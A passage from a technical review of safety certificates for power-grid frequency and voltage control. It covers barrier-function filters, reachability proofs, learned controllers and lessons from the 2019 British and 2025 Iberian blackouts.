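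Albustami, Taha and Johnson first defined the possible disturbances by bounding the derivatives of the load, as their theory suggests. In the two-area test, however, a load that held its maximum fourth derivative for 1.5 seconds would grow to about 4,000 times its normal size. They therefore assume that the load stays within 1% of a forecast, and they limit how fast the error can change. This represents forecast errors sensibly but leaves out unexpected outages.

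To represent the safety filter, the program either assumes that the filter never intervenes or allows ν to take any value within its limits at any time. The second option is valid because the filter's output always stays within those limits. Neither option uses the barrier condition, so a certificate can't show that the filter makes the grid safer.

### Two certified cases

The method was tested on the Kundur two-area system, a textbook grid with four generators, and on the 39-bus system with ten. One calculation on each gave a certificate:

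| | Two-area system | 39-bus system |
|---|---|---|
| Protected quantity | Voltage at four generators | Speed of ten generators |
| Limits | 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. | ±0.5 Hz |
| Forecast rise in load | 2% in 0.4 s | 2% in 0.8 s |
| Forecast error | 1% | 1% |
| Time covered | 1.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Smallest distance to a limit | 0.013 p.u. | 0.40 Hz |
| Width of the enclosure at the end | 0.042 to 0.052 p.u. | 0.107 to 0.117 Hz |

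The proofs use a detailed model, with more than 170 algebraic variables for the 39-bus system. Earlier reachability studies had verified grids of up to 30 buses, without a real-time safety filter. However, the certified disturbances are mild and the proofs cover only a short time. Frequency often falls for several seconds after a large outage, so a 2.5-second certificate could end before frequency reaches its nadir. On the two-area system, the enclosure takes up about half the permitted voltage band after only 1.5 seconds.

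*Power System CBFs* does not state which representation of the filter it used for each certificate. The filter can shift a voltage target by up to 0.10 p.u., twice the distance from nominal voltage to either limit. Allowing for every such shift would probably have pushed the enclosure past a limit, so the voltage certificate most likely applies to the grid with the filter inactive. In both cases, 50 randomly simulated trajectories stayed inside the enclosure, which is some evidence that the program is correct.

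The 39-bus calculation took about eight minutes, or 4 seconds per step. The one-time preparation of the equations is harder to scale. It took seconds for about 60 algebraic variables and minutes for 170, but did not finish in a practical time for a 140-bus grid with about 600.

General-purpose software reaches its limits even earlier. In *Beyond Binary Controllability*, Albustami, Taha and Kazma (2026) ran the reachability toolbox CORA on linearized grid models. It succeeded on the 9-bus system, where the final zonotopes had between 6,865 and 34,057 segments, but failed on the 39-bus and 200-bus systems. Albustami, Taha and Kazma avoid building the reachable set by calculating only how far a desired state lies outside what the controllers can reach in ten seconds. That distance grew with load and renewable output, partly because they also assumed tighter control limits in those cases.

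### Simulations with the filter running

Separate simulations tested the filter under larger disturbances. The table converts the reported barrier values to physical units, assuming a 60 Hz grid. It expresses voltages as distances from the nearest limit, in p.u.

| Grid and quantity | Disturbance | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-area, frequency | Loss of a generator | 0.66 Hz from nominal | 0.62 Hz from nominal |
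| Two-area, voltage | Load +5% in 0.2 s | 0.007 inside | 0.022 inside |
| Two-area, both | Load +5% in 0.2 s | Voltage 0.045 outside | Voltage 0.016 inside |
| 39-bus, frequency | Loss of a generator | 0.25 Hz from nominal | 0.09 Hz from nominal |
| 39-bus, voltage | Load +15% in 1 s | 0.11 outside | 0.03 outside |
| 39-bus, voltage | Load +20% in 2 s | Collapse after 2.6 s | 0.04 outside |

The filter helps voltage most. In the last test it prevented a collapse, at least until the simulation ended at 3.8 seconds, although voltage still left its band. It made little difference to frequency after the two-area system lost a generator. The governors could supply too little extra power, and frequency broke the 0.5 Hz limit both with and without the filter.

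Some of the comparisons are questionable. In the 39-bus frequency test, the filter never issued a command, yet the peak deviation differs between the runs with and without it. The two voltage tests use the same two-area load rise, but the unfiltered voltage stays within its limit in one and goes well outside it in the other. *Power System CBFs* explains neither difference. The runs may have differed in length or some other setting, so the table is weak evidence for how much the filter contributes.

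The simulation allows 20 milliseconds per step. In the two 39-bus voltage tests, the filter took 7 and 15 milliseconds on average but as long as 38 and 87, mostly to calculate the derivatives in the barrier conditions. The delays occurred while voltage was changing most nonlinearly, when a late command is likely to do the most harm. The two-area frequency filter took at most 1.5 milliseconds.

### Where the proof stops

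The theory covers smooth operation between switching events. It leaves out deadbands, valves that reach their limits, and protective relays, and the test scenarios were designed to avoid such limits. It also assumes that loads change smoothly, with the number of bounded derivatives equal to the relative degree. The simulated load rises follow a ninth-degree polynomial chosen to meet this requirement.

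Albustami, Taha and Johnson treat the jump caused by a power station failure as a switch between two smooth periods, with one model before the failure and another after it. The grid may start the second period outside the guaranteed set. With α = 1 and a limit 0.5 Hz below nominal, any outage that makes frequency fall faster than 0.5 Hz per second puts the grid outside the set immediately, because ψ₁ becomes negative. Their theory does not cover recovery from such a state.

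Slack enlarges the safe set, as it does in the filter of Cheng and colleagues, but here the bound depends on every stage. If each stage uses a constant αᵢ, slack of at most ξ allows h to fall to

−ξ/(α₁α₂…αᵣ)

where r is the relative degree. Because the penalty on slack is squared, the theorem without slack applies only while the filter leaves the command unchanged. The amounts can be large. In the two-area voltage test, slack reached 437, although voltage stayed within its limits. To keep h above −0.001 with that much slack, the four constants would have to average about 26 per second. The values used are not reported, so one can't tell whether the bound means anything in practice.

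Holding a command constant between steps has a similar effect. If the last barrier condition can change at a rate of at most L, a step of length Δt adds LΔt to the possible shortfall. Dividing by the same product gives the bound on h, so this part of the enlargement is proportional to Δt.

The model also assumes that the network settles instantly. Electromagnetic-transient tests of the local inverter filter showed that delays missing from a simpler model can cause violations. Neither test grid uses inverters for control. The filter adjusts governors and exciters, and extending it to inverter-based resources is future work.

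### No learned frequency controller among the certificates

These tests used only conventional controllers, so no learned policy was verified. Including one in the offline calculation would require bounding every output the neural network could produce over a whole set of states. This is possible for small networks. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) describes each neuron by inequalities that its input and output must satisfy, and uses semidefinite programs to find a box that contains every possible next state. The paper applies this method to a linear model of a four-area grid, with neural networks that had two hidden layers of ten neurons and had learned to imitate a predictive controller.

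Their calculation covered three one-second steps after a known change in load, starting from almost exactly nominal conditions. It computed bounds on the frequencies but did not check those bounds against an operating limit, and the model included neither bus voltages nor a safety filter. Unlike learned barriers checked on samples, the calculation covers every state in the starting box, but it is still far from certifying a reinforcement learning controller on a real grid.

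In *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022) used reachability to keep a reinforcement learning agent safe in a slower task. They calculated backwards from the end of a possible disconnection to find the battery charge levels from which a microgrid could supply itself throughout. A safety layer then projects the agent's trading and charging decisions onto ones that keep the batteries within these levels. The calculation is much easier than for frequency because the model needs only stored energy and power balance.

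For frequency, the option that allows ν to take any value within its limits avoids the need to analyse the neural network. If a grid is safe under every such command, it is safe with any learned policy that sends its commands through the same pre-filter and limits. However, the limits would have to be tight enough that even the worst sequence of commands does no harm, which would also restrict how much the policy could help in an emergency.

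## Evidence from real grids: two blackouts and tests on hardware

The certificates for filtered grids leave out protective relays, which disconnect equipment when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Relays were central to two large blackouts that investigators have reconstructed almost second by second. Neither investigation dealt with learned controllers, and neither event is evidence that a learned controller would have prevented or caused a blackout. But researchers can use the records to compare how real disturbances develop with the disturbance sets that safety proofs assume.

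### Britain, 9 August 2019

On that afternoon Britain's grid was supplying 29 GW of demand with an inertia of 210 GVA·s. The operator held enough automatic response to cover a loss of 1,000 MW, slightly more than the largest single loss it had to plan for. Lightning then struck a transmission line north of London. Protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, as intended, but National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) lists six losses of generation in the next minute and a half:

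| Time | Event | Loss (MW) | Total lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:52:33 | Small generators disconnect after the lightning strike | 150 | 150 |
| 16:52:33 | Hornsea offshore wind farm cuts its output | 737 | 887 |
| 16:52:34 | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station trips | 244 | 1,131 |
| 16:52:34 | Small generators disconnect because frequency is falling too fast | 350 | 1,481 |
| 16:52:58 | Frequency stops falling at 49.1 Hz | – | 1,481 |
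| 16:53:31 | First gas turbine at Little Barford trips | 210 | 1,691 |
| 16:53:49 | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz; relays disconnect 931 MW of demand | – | 1,691 |
| 16:53:58 | Staff shut down the second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 | 1,878 |

This table omits some losses. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) puts the total at 1,990 MW or more before any customers were cut off. That total includes a net loss of 200 MW when frequency reached 49 Hz and a gradual change of about 100 MW that the operator could not explain. Frequency fell to just below 48.8 Hz. About 1.15 million customers lost power, and all had it back within 45 minutes.

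Five weeks earlier, an interconnector from Belgium had failed while importing 1,000 MW. Demand, inertia and the amount of response were similar to those of 9 August, and frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz. The operator's precautions therefore worked for a loss at their design limit. On 9 August, the losses in the first second alone exceeded that limit.

### How relays enlarged the disturbance

Small generators on local networks have relays that shut them down if their part of the network becomes isolated from the main grid, because continuing to run could be dangerous. One type of relay trips when RoCoF exceeds a threshold, which was 0.125 Hz per second on many older units. This type cannot distinguish an isolated network from a whole grid that is short of power.

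The swing equation shows how narrow the margin was. With 210 GVA·s of inertia, M is 8.4 GW per hertz per second, so a sudden loss of 1.05 GW is enough to reach the RoCoF threshold. Hornsea and the steam turbine together lost 0.98 GW, which gives a RoCoF of 0.117 Hz per second. The 150 MW of small generators that the lightning had disconnected raised it to 0.135. The relays then removed another 350 MW (Ofgem gives a range of 350 to 430 MW), which raised it to 0.176. These are averages for the whole grid, and RoCoF differed from place to place. The inertia is also uncertain, and if it was 8% higher, the average RoCoF before the relays acted would have been just below the threshold. Ofgem criticized the operator for estimating demand's contribution to inertia from only eight events, all from 2016 and 2017.

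In the notation of the swing equation, the disturbance was no longer an outside input. It had become

d = d₀ − r − q

where d₀ is the original loss, r is the generation that trips on RoCoF and q is the generation that trips at 49 Hz. RoCoF depends on the control power u, so r does too, and a slower response can cause a larger disturbance. The relays also have a memory, because a generator that has tripped does not come back as soon as frequency recovers.

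In this model, an extra 0.08 GW would have brought RoCoF back below the threshold if it had arrived before the relays operated. The relays operated within about a second, but the contracted response took ten seconds to reach 650 MW. Even a very fast inverter cannot change the initial RoCoF after a sudden loss. It can only shorten the time RoCoF stays above the threshold, and whether that helps depends on how long the relay takes to operate.

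Changing the relays is a more direct remedy. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) describes a programme that was raising the thresholds to 1 Hz per second, or 0.5 Hz per second for thermal generators. At that afternoon's inertia, it would take a sudden loss of 4.2 GW to reach even the lower threshold.

Load shedding was less effective than planned for a similar reason. According to Ofgem, local networks disconnected 892 MW of net demand, but demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW. This suggests that about another 550 MW of small generation was lost at the same time. If a controller's model had equated each disconnected megawatt with a one-megawatt drop in demand on the transmission grid, it would have overestimated the effect of load shedding by a factor of about 2.5.

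### What the disturbance set would have had to contain

The proof for a robust invariant set holds even when disturbances depend on the controller's actions, because it covers every sequence of disturbances in W. This includes disturbances from relays that react to the controller, provided W is large enough to contain them.

If the aim had been to keep frequency above 49.2 Hz, relays that trip at 49 Hz would never operate and neither would load shedding, so W could leave out the generation lost at those frequencies. W would still have to include the 1,878 MW in the table, because the RoCoF relays can trip while frequency is close to nominal.

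The record also allows a rough estimate of the damping, D. When frequency stopped falling at 49.1 Hz, the response was supplying nearly 0.9 GW of the missing 1.48 GW. The fall in demand must have covered the other 0.6 GW or so, which makes D about 0.7 GW per hertz. By the headroom condition for a one-area grid, staying above 49.2 Hz after a loss of 1.88 GW requires at least 1.3 GW of control power, compared with 0.4 GW for a loss of 1 GW. The operator had contracted 1.02 GW of primary response, and Ofgem found that providers delivered 17% less than they should have. Ofgem does not think that full delivery would have avoided the disconnections.

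The bound of 1.88 GW would have been hard to choose in advance, because Britain's secured events do not include simultaneous large losses. But Ofgem also found that a single fault on a double-circuit line near Saltend in Yorkshire could have removed at least 1,600 MW that day once the relays had reacted. An engineer who set W from the largest power station alone would have missed this case too.

The timing of losses matters as well as their total. In Wan and colleagues' simulated British grid, each loss stays constant throughout an episode. On 9 August, frequency had already begun to recover when the first gas turbine tripped, and the operator had no automatic response left. A guarantee for repeated losses has to account for the headroom that earlier losses have used. Load shedding also disconnected some providers of response and reserve, so the set of available actions U shrank during the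 event.

The right frequency limit for a controller was not obvious. About 60 trains shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, and half of them needed a technician to restart them. A controller designed to stay above 48.8 Hz, where load shedding starts, would have classified frequencies between 48.8 and 49 Hz as safe.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with a voltage problem. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth in every cycle as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of its current, so a lightly loaded line tends to raise voltage.

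ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The timeline below combines the panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), with the detailed account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power oscillates 0.63 times a second, mainly within Iberia |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Iberia swings against the eastern end of the European grid, once every five seconds |
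| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Voltage rises; large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and small ones by 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
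| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects |

The panel found no single root cause. The oscillations had ended before the collapse, but the measures used to damp them left the grid more vulnerable. Operators reduced exports to France and reconnected lines, so each line carried less current and voltage rose. While voltage was low, they had also switched off some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. They had to switch the reactors back on manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

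Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the active power they produced. If the ratio is 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) per megawatt, losing 355 MW of generation also removes 71 megavars of absorption, which raises voltage and can trip another plant. Conventional generators were supposed to counteract such changes, but several did not meet their requirements. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade.

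A shortage of inertia did not cause the blackout. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), a presentation by a power systems researcher at Imperial College London, rates inertia as more than adequate. The panel's simulations also show that more inertia would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe, because the forces that hold the two parts of the grid together weakened too quickly as generators disconnected.

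ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind, because no earlier European blackout had come from a cascade of overvoltage trips. A disturbance set based only on past blackouts would have missed it. But the panel saw strong similarities with the causes of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, so there had been some warning.

### What a frequency-only filter could have measured

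For most of this sequence, a frequency-only filter would have had little to respond to. Until the last seconds, Iberia was synchronized with the rest of continental Europe, whose generators shared the effect of each loss. EPRI (2025), an American power-industry research institute, points to a frequency step of about 0.05 Hz at 12:30, which may have been an ordinary effect of the electricity market. That is smaller than even the narrow ±0.07 Hz band in Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's tests. The oscillations would have been visible in frequency measurements, but a barrier filter acts only when frequency approaches a limit too quickly and isn't designed to damp oscillations.

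The frequency emergency in Iberia came at the end, when frequency fell to 48 Hz between 12:33:18 and 12:33:21, according to early ENTSO-E data that EPRI reproduces. If it started near 50 Hz, it fell at roughly 0.7 Hz per second. A plant controller that sends new commands once a second, as at one of the French solar plants that Ghimire and colleagues describe, could have updated them about three times in that interval. A filter inside each inverter could have reacted sooner, but only in plants that were still connected and had headroom.

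More active power might not have helped either. An inverter's current limit applies to active and reactive power together. At normal voltage, an inverter rated at 100 MVA that delivers 95 MW can still absorb up to 31 megavars, since √(100² − 95²) ≈ 31. At 100 MW it can absorb none. A filter that requires full active power to support frequency can therefore use up the capacity needed to control voltage. With Spain's fixed ratio, however, a plant that raised its output would have absorbed more reactive power. The net effect therefore depends on the control mode and on how the extra power changes flows on nearby lines.

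Load shedding is the clearest example of this conflict. It was the right response to falling frequency and worked as designed. But as Bialek explains, the disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power, and the lines that supplied them now carried less current, so voltage rose further and more generators tripped. If frequency were the only state in its model, the filter would classify load shedding as safe, because disconnecting load moves frequency away from its lower limit.

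Adding voltage to the model, as *Power System CBFs* does, would address part of the problem, but the filter would also need the actual thresholds at which equipment disconnects. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV on the 400 kV network, but Bialek notes that plants were tripping while transmission voltage was still below that limit. The panel found that some relays had lower thresholds than the rules required and that others tripped without the expected delay. Those plants could therefore have disconnected even if a filter had kept every transmission voltage within its official limit.

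The two blackouts are hard to represent in a disturbance set for different reasons. In Britain, the extra losses depended on frequency and RoCoF, so a one-area model could include them if the relay settings were known. In Iberia, they depended on local voltages, which a one-area model does not contain. A bound on lost megawatts could cover the roughly 2.5 GW lost before load shedding began, but not the separation from France that followed. Once those links opened, Iberia had its own frequency and a different inertia, so an invariant set computed for the connected grid no longer applied.

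### From simulation to hardware

Tabas and Zhang, Cui and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Wan and colleagues tested their learned frequency controllers in simulation. Zhou and colleagues used records from a real grid, but for dispatch, and Vu and colleagues' controller regulates voltage. None of these experiments tested learned frequency control in the field.

The shutdown at the Hornsea wind farm shows how much such a test can matter, even for conventional software. The turbines ran the manufacturer's standard settings. When the lightning disturbed the voltage, the onshore equipment responded correctly, but the turbine controllers did not, and two of the farm's three sections shut down. One transformer and one offshore circuit were out of service, which weakened the farm's internal network and contributed to the instability.

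In simulations before the blackout, the wind farm's operator, Ørsted, and the manufacturer had found problems with voltage control at the planned full output of 1,200 MW. They had not predicted any at 799 MW, the output at the time, or a shutdown at any output. A similar instability had occurred about ten minutes before the blackout without reducing output. A software update was due on 13 August, and Ørsted installed it on 10 August, the day after the blackout. Ofgem found that the grid operator had relied heavily on Ørsted's own certification that the wind farm met the rules.

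A hardware-in-the-loop test could expose some of these problems. It connects a physical controller, and sometimes a physical inverter, to a grid simulated in real time, so that real measurement errors, computing times and command delays affect the result. For a learned frequency controller, the test would have to include weak network configurations as well as large outages, and it should also include faulty measurements. A safety filter needs a rule for when sensors disagree, as the three speed sensors did at Little Barford, causing the steam turbine to shut down.

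Even a thorough test of one controller does not check the relays on thousands of other generators. Ofgem reports that some inverters may have internal settings that neither their owners nor the network companies know about. The Iberian panel recommends that operators investigate unexpected generator trips during normal operation to find and correct faulty settings before a large disturbance.

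## How renewable variability weakens the guarantees, and what learning adds

The controllers in the preceding sections offer different kinds of guarantees. Su and colleagues classify such methods by whether their constraints are hard or soft, and count both a Lyapunov method for primary frequency control and the gauge map as hard. But the Lyapunov method guarantees that the grid settles, while the gauge map ensures that it stays within its limits. The proofs also rest on different assumptions, which the table lists for the main designs.

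| Controller | Grid model | Assumed disturbances | Power limits | Information needed | Guarantee | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulator only | Sampled load changes and line shutdowns | Not part of any proof | State of the whole grid | None; training targets an average | 20,000 static cases from the East China grid |
| Cui and colleagues | Lossless network | A constant imbalance | Saturation does not affect stability | Own frequency | Stability | 39-bus simulation with more detailed generators |
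| Tabas and Zhang | Linear network | Any sequence within a fixed range | Included | Angles and frequencies of all generators | Limits on frequency and angles | 9-bus simulation with the same linear model |
| Yuan and colleagues | Lossless network | Any size, but temporary | None | Own frequency, line flows, net load; signals from neighbours | Frequency limits and stability | 39-bus simulation of a two-second loss |
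| AdapSafe | One frequency, with errors estimated from data | A constant loss of generation | Included, with slack | Frequency, governor power, assumed loss | None that covers the whole controller | 50 simulated outages |
| Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese | Reduced network | Loads that change without jumps | Any shortfall enters the error bound | Own frequency and RoCoF | Bounded distance from an ideal filter | 39-bus electromagnetic-transient simulation |
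| *Power System CBFs* | Detailed network with voltages | Forecast load with a 1% error | Included | Every state, load and load derivative | No violation for 1.5 or 2.5 seconds | 39-bus reachability calculation |
| Mo and Liu | One frequency per area | Step changes in net load | Included and assumed sufficient | Own frequency, net load, tie-line flows | Frequency limits and stability | 15-minute simulation with changing inertia |

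On a windy or sunny day, several of these assumptions can fail together, because larger disturbances, lower inertia and uncertain headroom tend to coincide.

### One certified controller under three changes

In the one-frequency example from the gauge map (M = 2.5, D = 1, steps of 0.05 seconds), 3 GW of inverters keep the frequency deviation x within 0.5 Hz under disturbances of up to 3 GW.

Suppose disturbances can reach 4 GW. At x = 0.5, the next state stays in the band only if 0.49 + 0.02(u + 4) ≤ 0.5, or u ≤ −3.5. The inverters can withdraw only 3 GW, so no safe action exists and the gauge map is undefined. A narrower band inside the limits does not help, because the inverters can guarantee a band of half-width s only if 3 + s ≥ 4. The smallest band they can guarantee is therefore 1 Hz on either side of nominal.

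Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derive general conditions of this kind for linear systems. They scale up a disturbance set until no controller can hold the state within its limits. For the example, their test after k steps reduces to the sign of

0.5 + 3(1 − 0.98^(k−1)) − 4(1 − 0.98^k)

The first term is the width of the band, the second is the most the inverters can offset, and the third is the most the disturbance can add. The inverters have one step fewer because the last disturbance arrives after their last action. The expression turns negative at k = 32, so no controller can guarantee that the frequency stays within the band for 32 steps (1.6 seconds), even if it starts at its nominal value. This holds for every rule that maps the state to an action within the power limits, so better training cannot change it. For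 a long horizon, the same test gives 3.5 GW as the largest disturbance that any controller could withstand.

Now suppose disturbances stay within 3 GW but headroom falls to 2 GW. At x = 0.5, the filter requires the inverters to withdraw 2.5 GW, which they cannot do. If they withdraw the full 2 GW, the next state is 0.49 + 0.02(3 − 2) = 0.51 Hz, and if the disturbance persists, the frequency deviation drifts towards 1 Hz. With 2 GW of headroom, the inverters can guarantee this band only against disturbances of up to 2.5 GW.

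Lower inertia causes a less obvious failure. If M halves to 1.25, the true next state is

x′ = 0.96x + 0.04(u + d)

but the filter still uses the old equation. At x = 0.4 it certifies every action up to u = 2.4. With the worst disturbance, that action now leads to 0.384 + 0.04 × 5.4 = 0.60 Hz. The linear action, u = −2.2, leads to at most 0.416 Hz.

A trained policy has little reason to add 2.4 GW when frequency is already high. But it may well leave the inverters idle (u = 0) to save money, which can lead to 0.504 Hz, just outside the band. At 0.60 Hz the old equation gives no safe action, so the controller would need a fallback. Withdrawing the full 3 GW would bring frequency back inside the band within five steps, even if the worst disturbance continued.

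### Why bold actions leave less margin

Let x̂ be the next state that the filter predicts and r the assumed inertia divided by the true inertia. The true next state is then

x′ = x + r(x̂ − x)

Halving the inertia doubles the frequency change in each step. The linear action changes frequency by at most 0.008 Hz in the old model, so the doubled change is at most 0.016 Hz. The largest certified action uses all of the 0.1 Hz left before the limit, so doubling its change takes frequency 0.1 Hz past the limit.

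In this example, halving the inertia leaves the band invariant but makes the filter's list of safe actions out of date. The linear controller would keep frequency inside the band until M fell to about an eighth of its original value. A learned policy achieves its lower cost by using more of the filter's safe actions than the linear controller does, so it depends more on the model's accuracy.

The designer can give up some of this freedom to gain margin. Tabas and Zhang note that the steepness of the network's output function can steer actions towards or away from the edge of the safe set. A strict cap on the output would guarantee that actions stay away from the edge. If the output v never exceeds 0.45 in size, the gauge map goes at most 45% of the way from the linear action to the edge. In the example, that is enough to keep frequency inside the band after inertia halves. However, the cap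 limits the policy to 1.35 GW in either direction at nominal frequency, although 3 GW would be safe.

### Enlarging the disturbance set

A larger assumed maximum W protects against larger disturbances as long as the inverters have enough power to counter them. Raising W from 3 to 3.5 GW lowers the highest safe action at x = 0.4 from 2.4 to 1.9 GW. The policy loses little freedom over most of the band, but at the edge (x = 0.5) its only safe action is full power. Above 3.5 GW, the guarantee no longer holds.

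Tabas and Zhang also suggest representing model errors as fictitious disturbances. This works poorly for inertia. If inertia halves, the error is equivalent to extra power of u + d − x, which can reach 3 + 3 + 0.5 = 6.5 GW. The example has only 0.5 GW to spare, which covers a fall in inertia of about 7%. The method is pessimistic because it treats the error as unrelated to the action, although the controller could keep the error small by choosing moderate actions.

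Putting the lowest expected inertia into the filter's inequalities works much better. With M = 1.25, the safe range at x = 0.4 is [−3, −0.1] instead of [−3, 2.4], and the filter starts to exclude actions at 0.27 Hz instead of 0.39 Hz. The guarantee then holds for any inertia of 1.25 or more. If the model also includes rotor angles, the invariant set depends on inertia, so the designer has to find one set that works across the whole range of inertia values.

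### Setting the bounds from wind and solar data

Tabas and Zhang base the disturbance set W on the capacity of the uncontrolled loads and renewable plants. A 1 GW wind farm therefore counts as a possible 1 GW disturbance at every step, although its output seldom changes that much within seconds. Measured fluctuations would justify a smaller set, especially for many plants together, but the bound would then be only statistical.

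*Data-driven Communication and Control Design for Distributed Frequency Regulation with Black-box Inverters* (2025) includes a simulation in which power at every bus with inertia fluctuates randomly by up to 0.5 p.u. in either direction, and a step disturbance of 2 p.u. hits one bus. The controller stabilizes frequency even though its power commands saturate. If ten buses fluctuated in this way, a worst-case disturbance set would have to allow a total fluctuation of 5 p.u., more than twice the step. If the fluctuations were independent, however, the standard deviation of their total would be only 0.9 p.u., and the total would exceed 2.5 p.u. less than 1% of the time. Halving the set would therefore seem to give up little protection.

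That would be risky for two reasons. Clouds and weather fronts affect neighbouring plants together, so their fluctuations are not independent. And a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds takes 1.7 million steps a day, so even a rate of 0.5% means more than 8,000 steps a day outside the set. The proof would not cover those steps, although most would do no harm because frequency would be far from its limit.

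Using the largest fluctuation on record doesn't give a firm bound either. Suppose an engineer records the largest fluctuation in each hour of a year and sets W to the highest of these 8,760 values. If the climate and the plants stay the same, an average of one hour in the following year will exceed W. New wind and solar plants would make such hours more frequent. Wind and solar records also leave out the loss of generators that trip on RoCoF, and such trips enlarged the British disturbance of August 2019.

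A forecast can shrink the set further, since only the forecast error remains unknown. Mo and Liu argue that net load changes little over the few seconds that matter, so short-term predictions should be accurate. They test an error of 5%, while *Power System CBFs* assumes 1%. As a rough illustration, these errors are 1.45 GW and 0.29 GW on a grid with 29 GW of net load, so the choice of error alone could determine whether a safe action exists. Outages would be an additional disturbance.

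The bounds could also change with the weather and time of day. Solar output cannot fluctuate at night, so a smaller W would be enough then, and the policy could choose from more actions. But when W grows again, the grid must already be in a state from which the controller can handle the larger disturbances.

*Algebraic Characterization of Time-Varying Set Invariance* (2026) develops conditions for keeping a system's state inside a set that changes over time. It applies them to a grid-forming inverter after a load disturbance, where the allowed frequency band narrows exponentially towards a strict tolerance. The state must move inwards at least as fast as the edge of the band does. If the band narrows too quickly, the inverter cannot bring frequency back in time and the guarantee fails.

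In the one-frequency example, 3 GW of inverter power can only offset the 3 GW disturbance, so damping alone brings frequency back, at a rate of Dx/M. The band can therefore narrow by at most 40% of its current width per second, and needs about four seconds to go from 0.5 to 0.1 Hz. That is fast enough for sunrise, but possibly not for a line failure that isolates part of the grid.

### Estimating inertia while the grid runs

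If a controller knew the present inertia, it could use the correct safe set. In the swing equation, the inertia M equals a sudden change in power divided by the change in RoCoF that it causes. A large outage allows a precise estimate of M, but the controller needs the estimate before the outage. Small test pulses give less precise estimates. With M = 2.5, a pulse of 0.1 GW changes RoCoF by 0.04 Hz per second, and a measurement error of 0.01 Hz per second in either direction puts the estimate between 2 and 3.3. Averaging 100 pulses would reduce the random part of the error tenfold, if inertia stayed constant during the pulses.

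Moderate errors in the inertia estimate are manageable. If the estimate is 10% too high, the example's filter can let frequency pass its limit by about 0.011 Hz, so narrowing the band by that amount restores the guarantee. An estimate that is too low only makes the filter more conservative. Where the grid operator enforces a minimum inertia, as Britain's does, the filter can safely use that minimum instead of an estimate. The minimum no longer applies if part of the grid separates, as Iberia did in 2025.

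A barrier condition depends less on inertia than the safe action set does, because once frequency reaches its lower limit, the condition allows no further fall, whatever the inertia M. This probably helped Mo and Liu's controller stay within its limits in the 15-minute test with changing inertia. Damping also varied by 5% during the test, and net load in one area nearly doubled within 100 seconds. Their stability theorem assumes that inertia and damping are known, and they leave a proof for uncertain values to future work.

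A learned policy can also infer a grid's properties without calculating M. *LLMs are Few-Shot Decision-Makers* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one policy trained for several microgrids, small grids that can run on their own. The policy has the structure of the GPT-2 language model but only 1.3 million parameters. Before it acts, it receives a short record of how an expert controller ran the same microgrid, much as a user gives a chatbot a few examples. The record implicitly contains the microgrid's inertia, damping and power range, which operators often cannot measure.

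The experts were policies trained separately on each of eight simulated microgrids with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. Each supplied 240 hours of records. Yang and colleagues then tested the shared policy for 48 hours on each microgrid, with limits of 49.9 and 50.1 Hz. It broke no limit on seven of them. The eighth had deliberately low inertia:

| Policy on the low-inertia microgrid | Mean deviation (Hz) | Mean hourly violation (Hz) |
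|---|---|---|
| Expert trained on this microgrid alone | 0.0031 | 0 |
| One PPO policy trained on all eight | 0.0201 | 0.0007 |
| Policy with expert records, basic version | 0.0346 | 0.0545 |
| Policy with expert records, full method | 0.0092 | 0.0108 |

The full method adds training that teaches the network to tell the microgrids apart. Its mean deviation was less than half that of the shared PPO policy, but its violations were about 15 times as large. Choosing the policy with the lowest mean deviation would therefore have made the system much less safe.

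Yang and colleagues selected segments of the record in which frequency fluctuated strongly, because calm operation reveals little about inertia. When they picked segments at random instead, violations on the low-inertia microgrid rose by nearly 70%. An operator might therefore lack a useful record if the grid has stayed calm since a recent change in inertia.

On a ninth microgrid that the policy was not trained on, the mean deviation exceeded 0.01 Hz until the researchers retrained about a tenth of the parameters. Two hours of expert records were enough for a clear improvement, but producing them requires a good controller for the new grid. The policy also acts only every four seconds, which is too slow to stop the frequency from falling after a large outage, and it has no safety guarantee.

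### Holding headroom in reserve

The example needs 2.5 GW of headroom at the edge of the band, regardless of inertia. A battery would have to supply this power until slower reserves replaced it. If that took 15 minutes, the battery would need 625 MWh of stored energy. The power limit U does not account for stored energy, so a filter could certify an action that the battery can sustain for only one minute.

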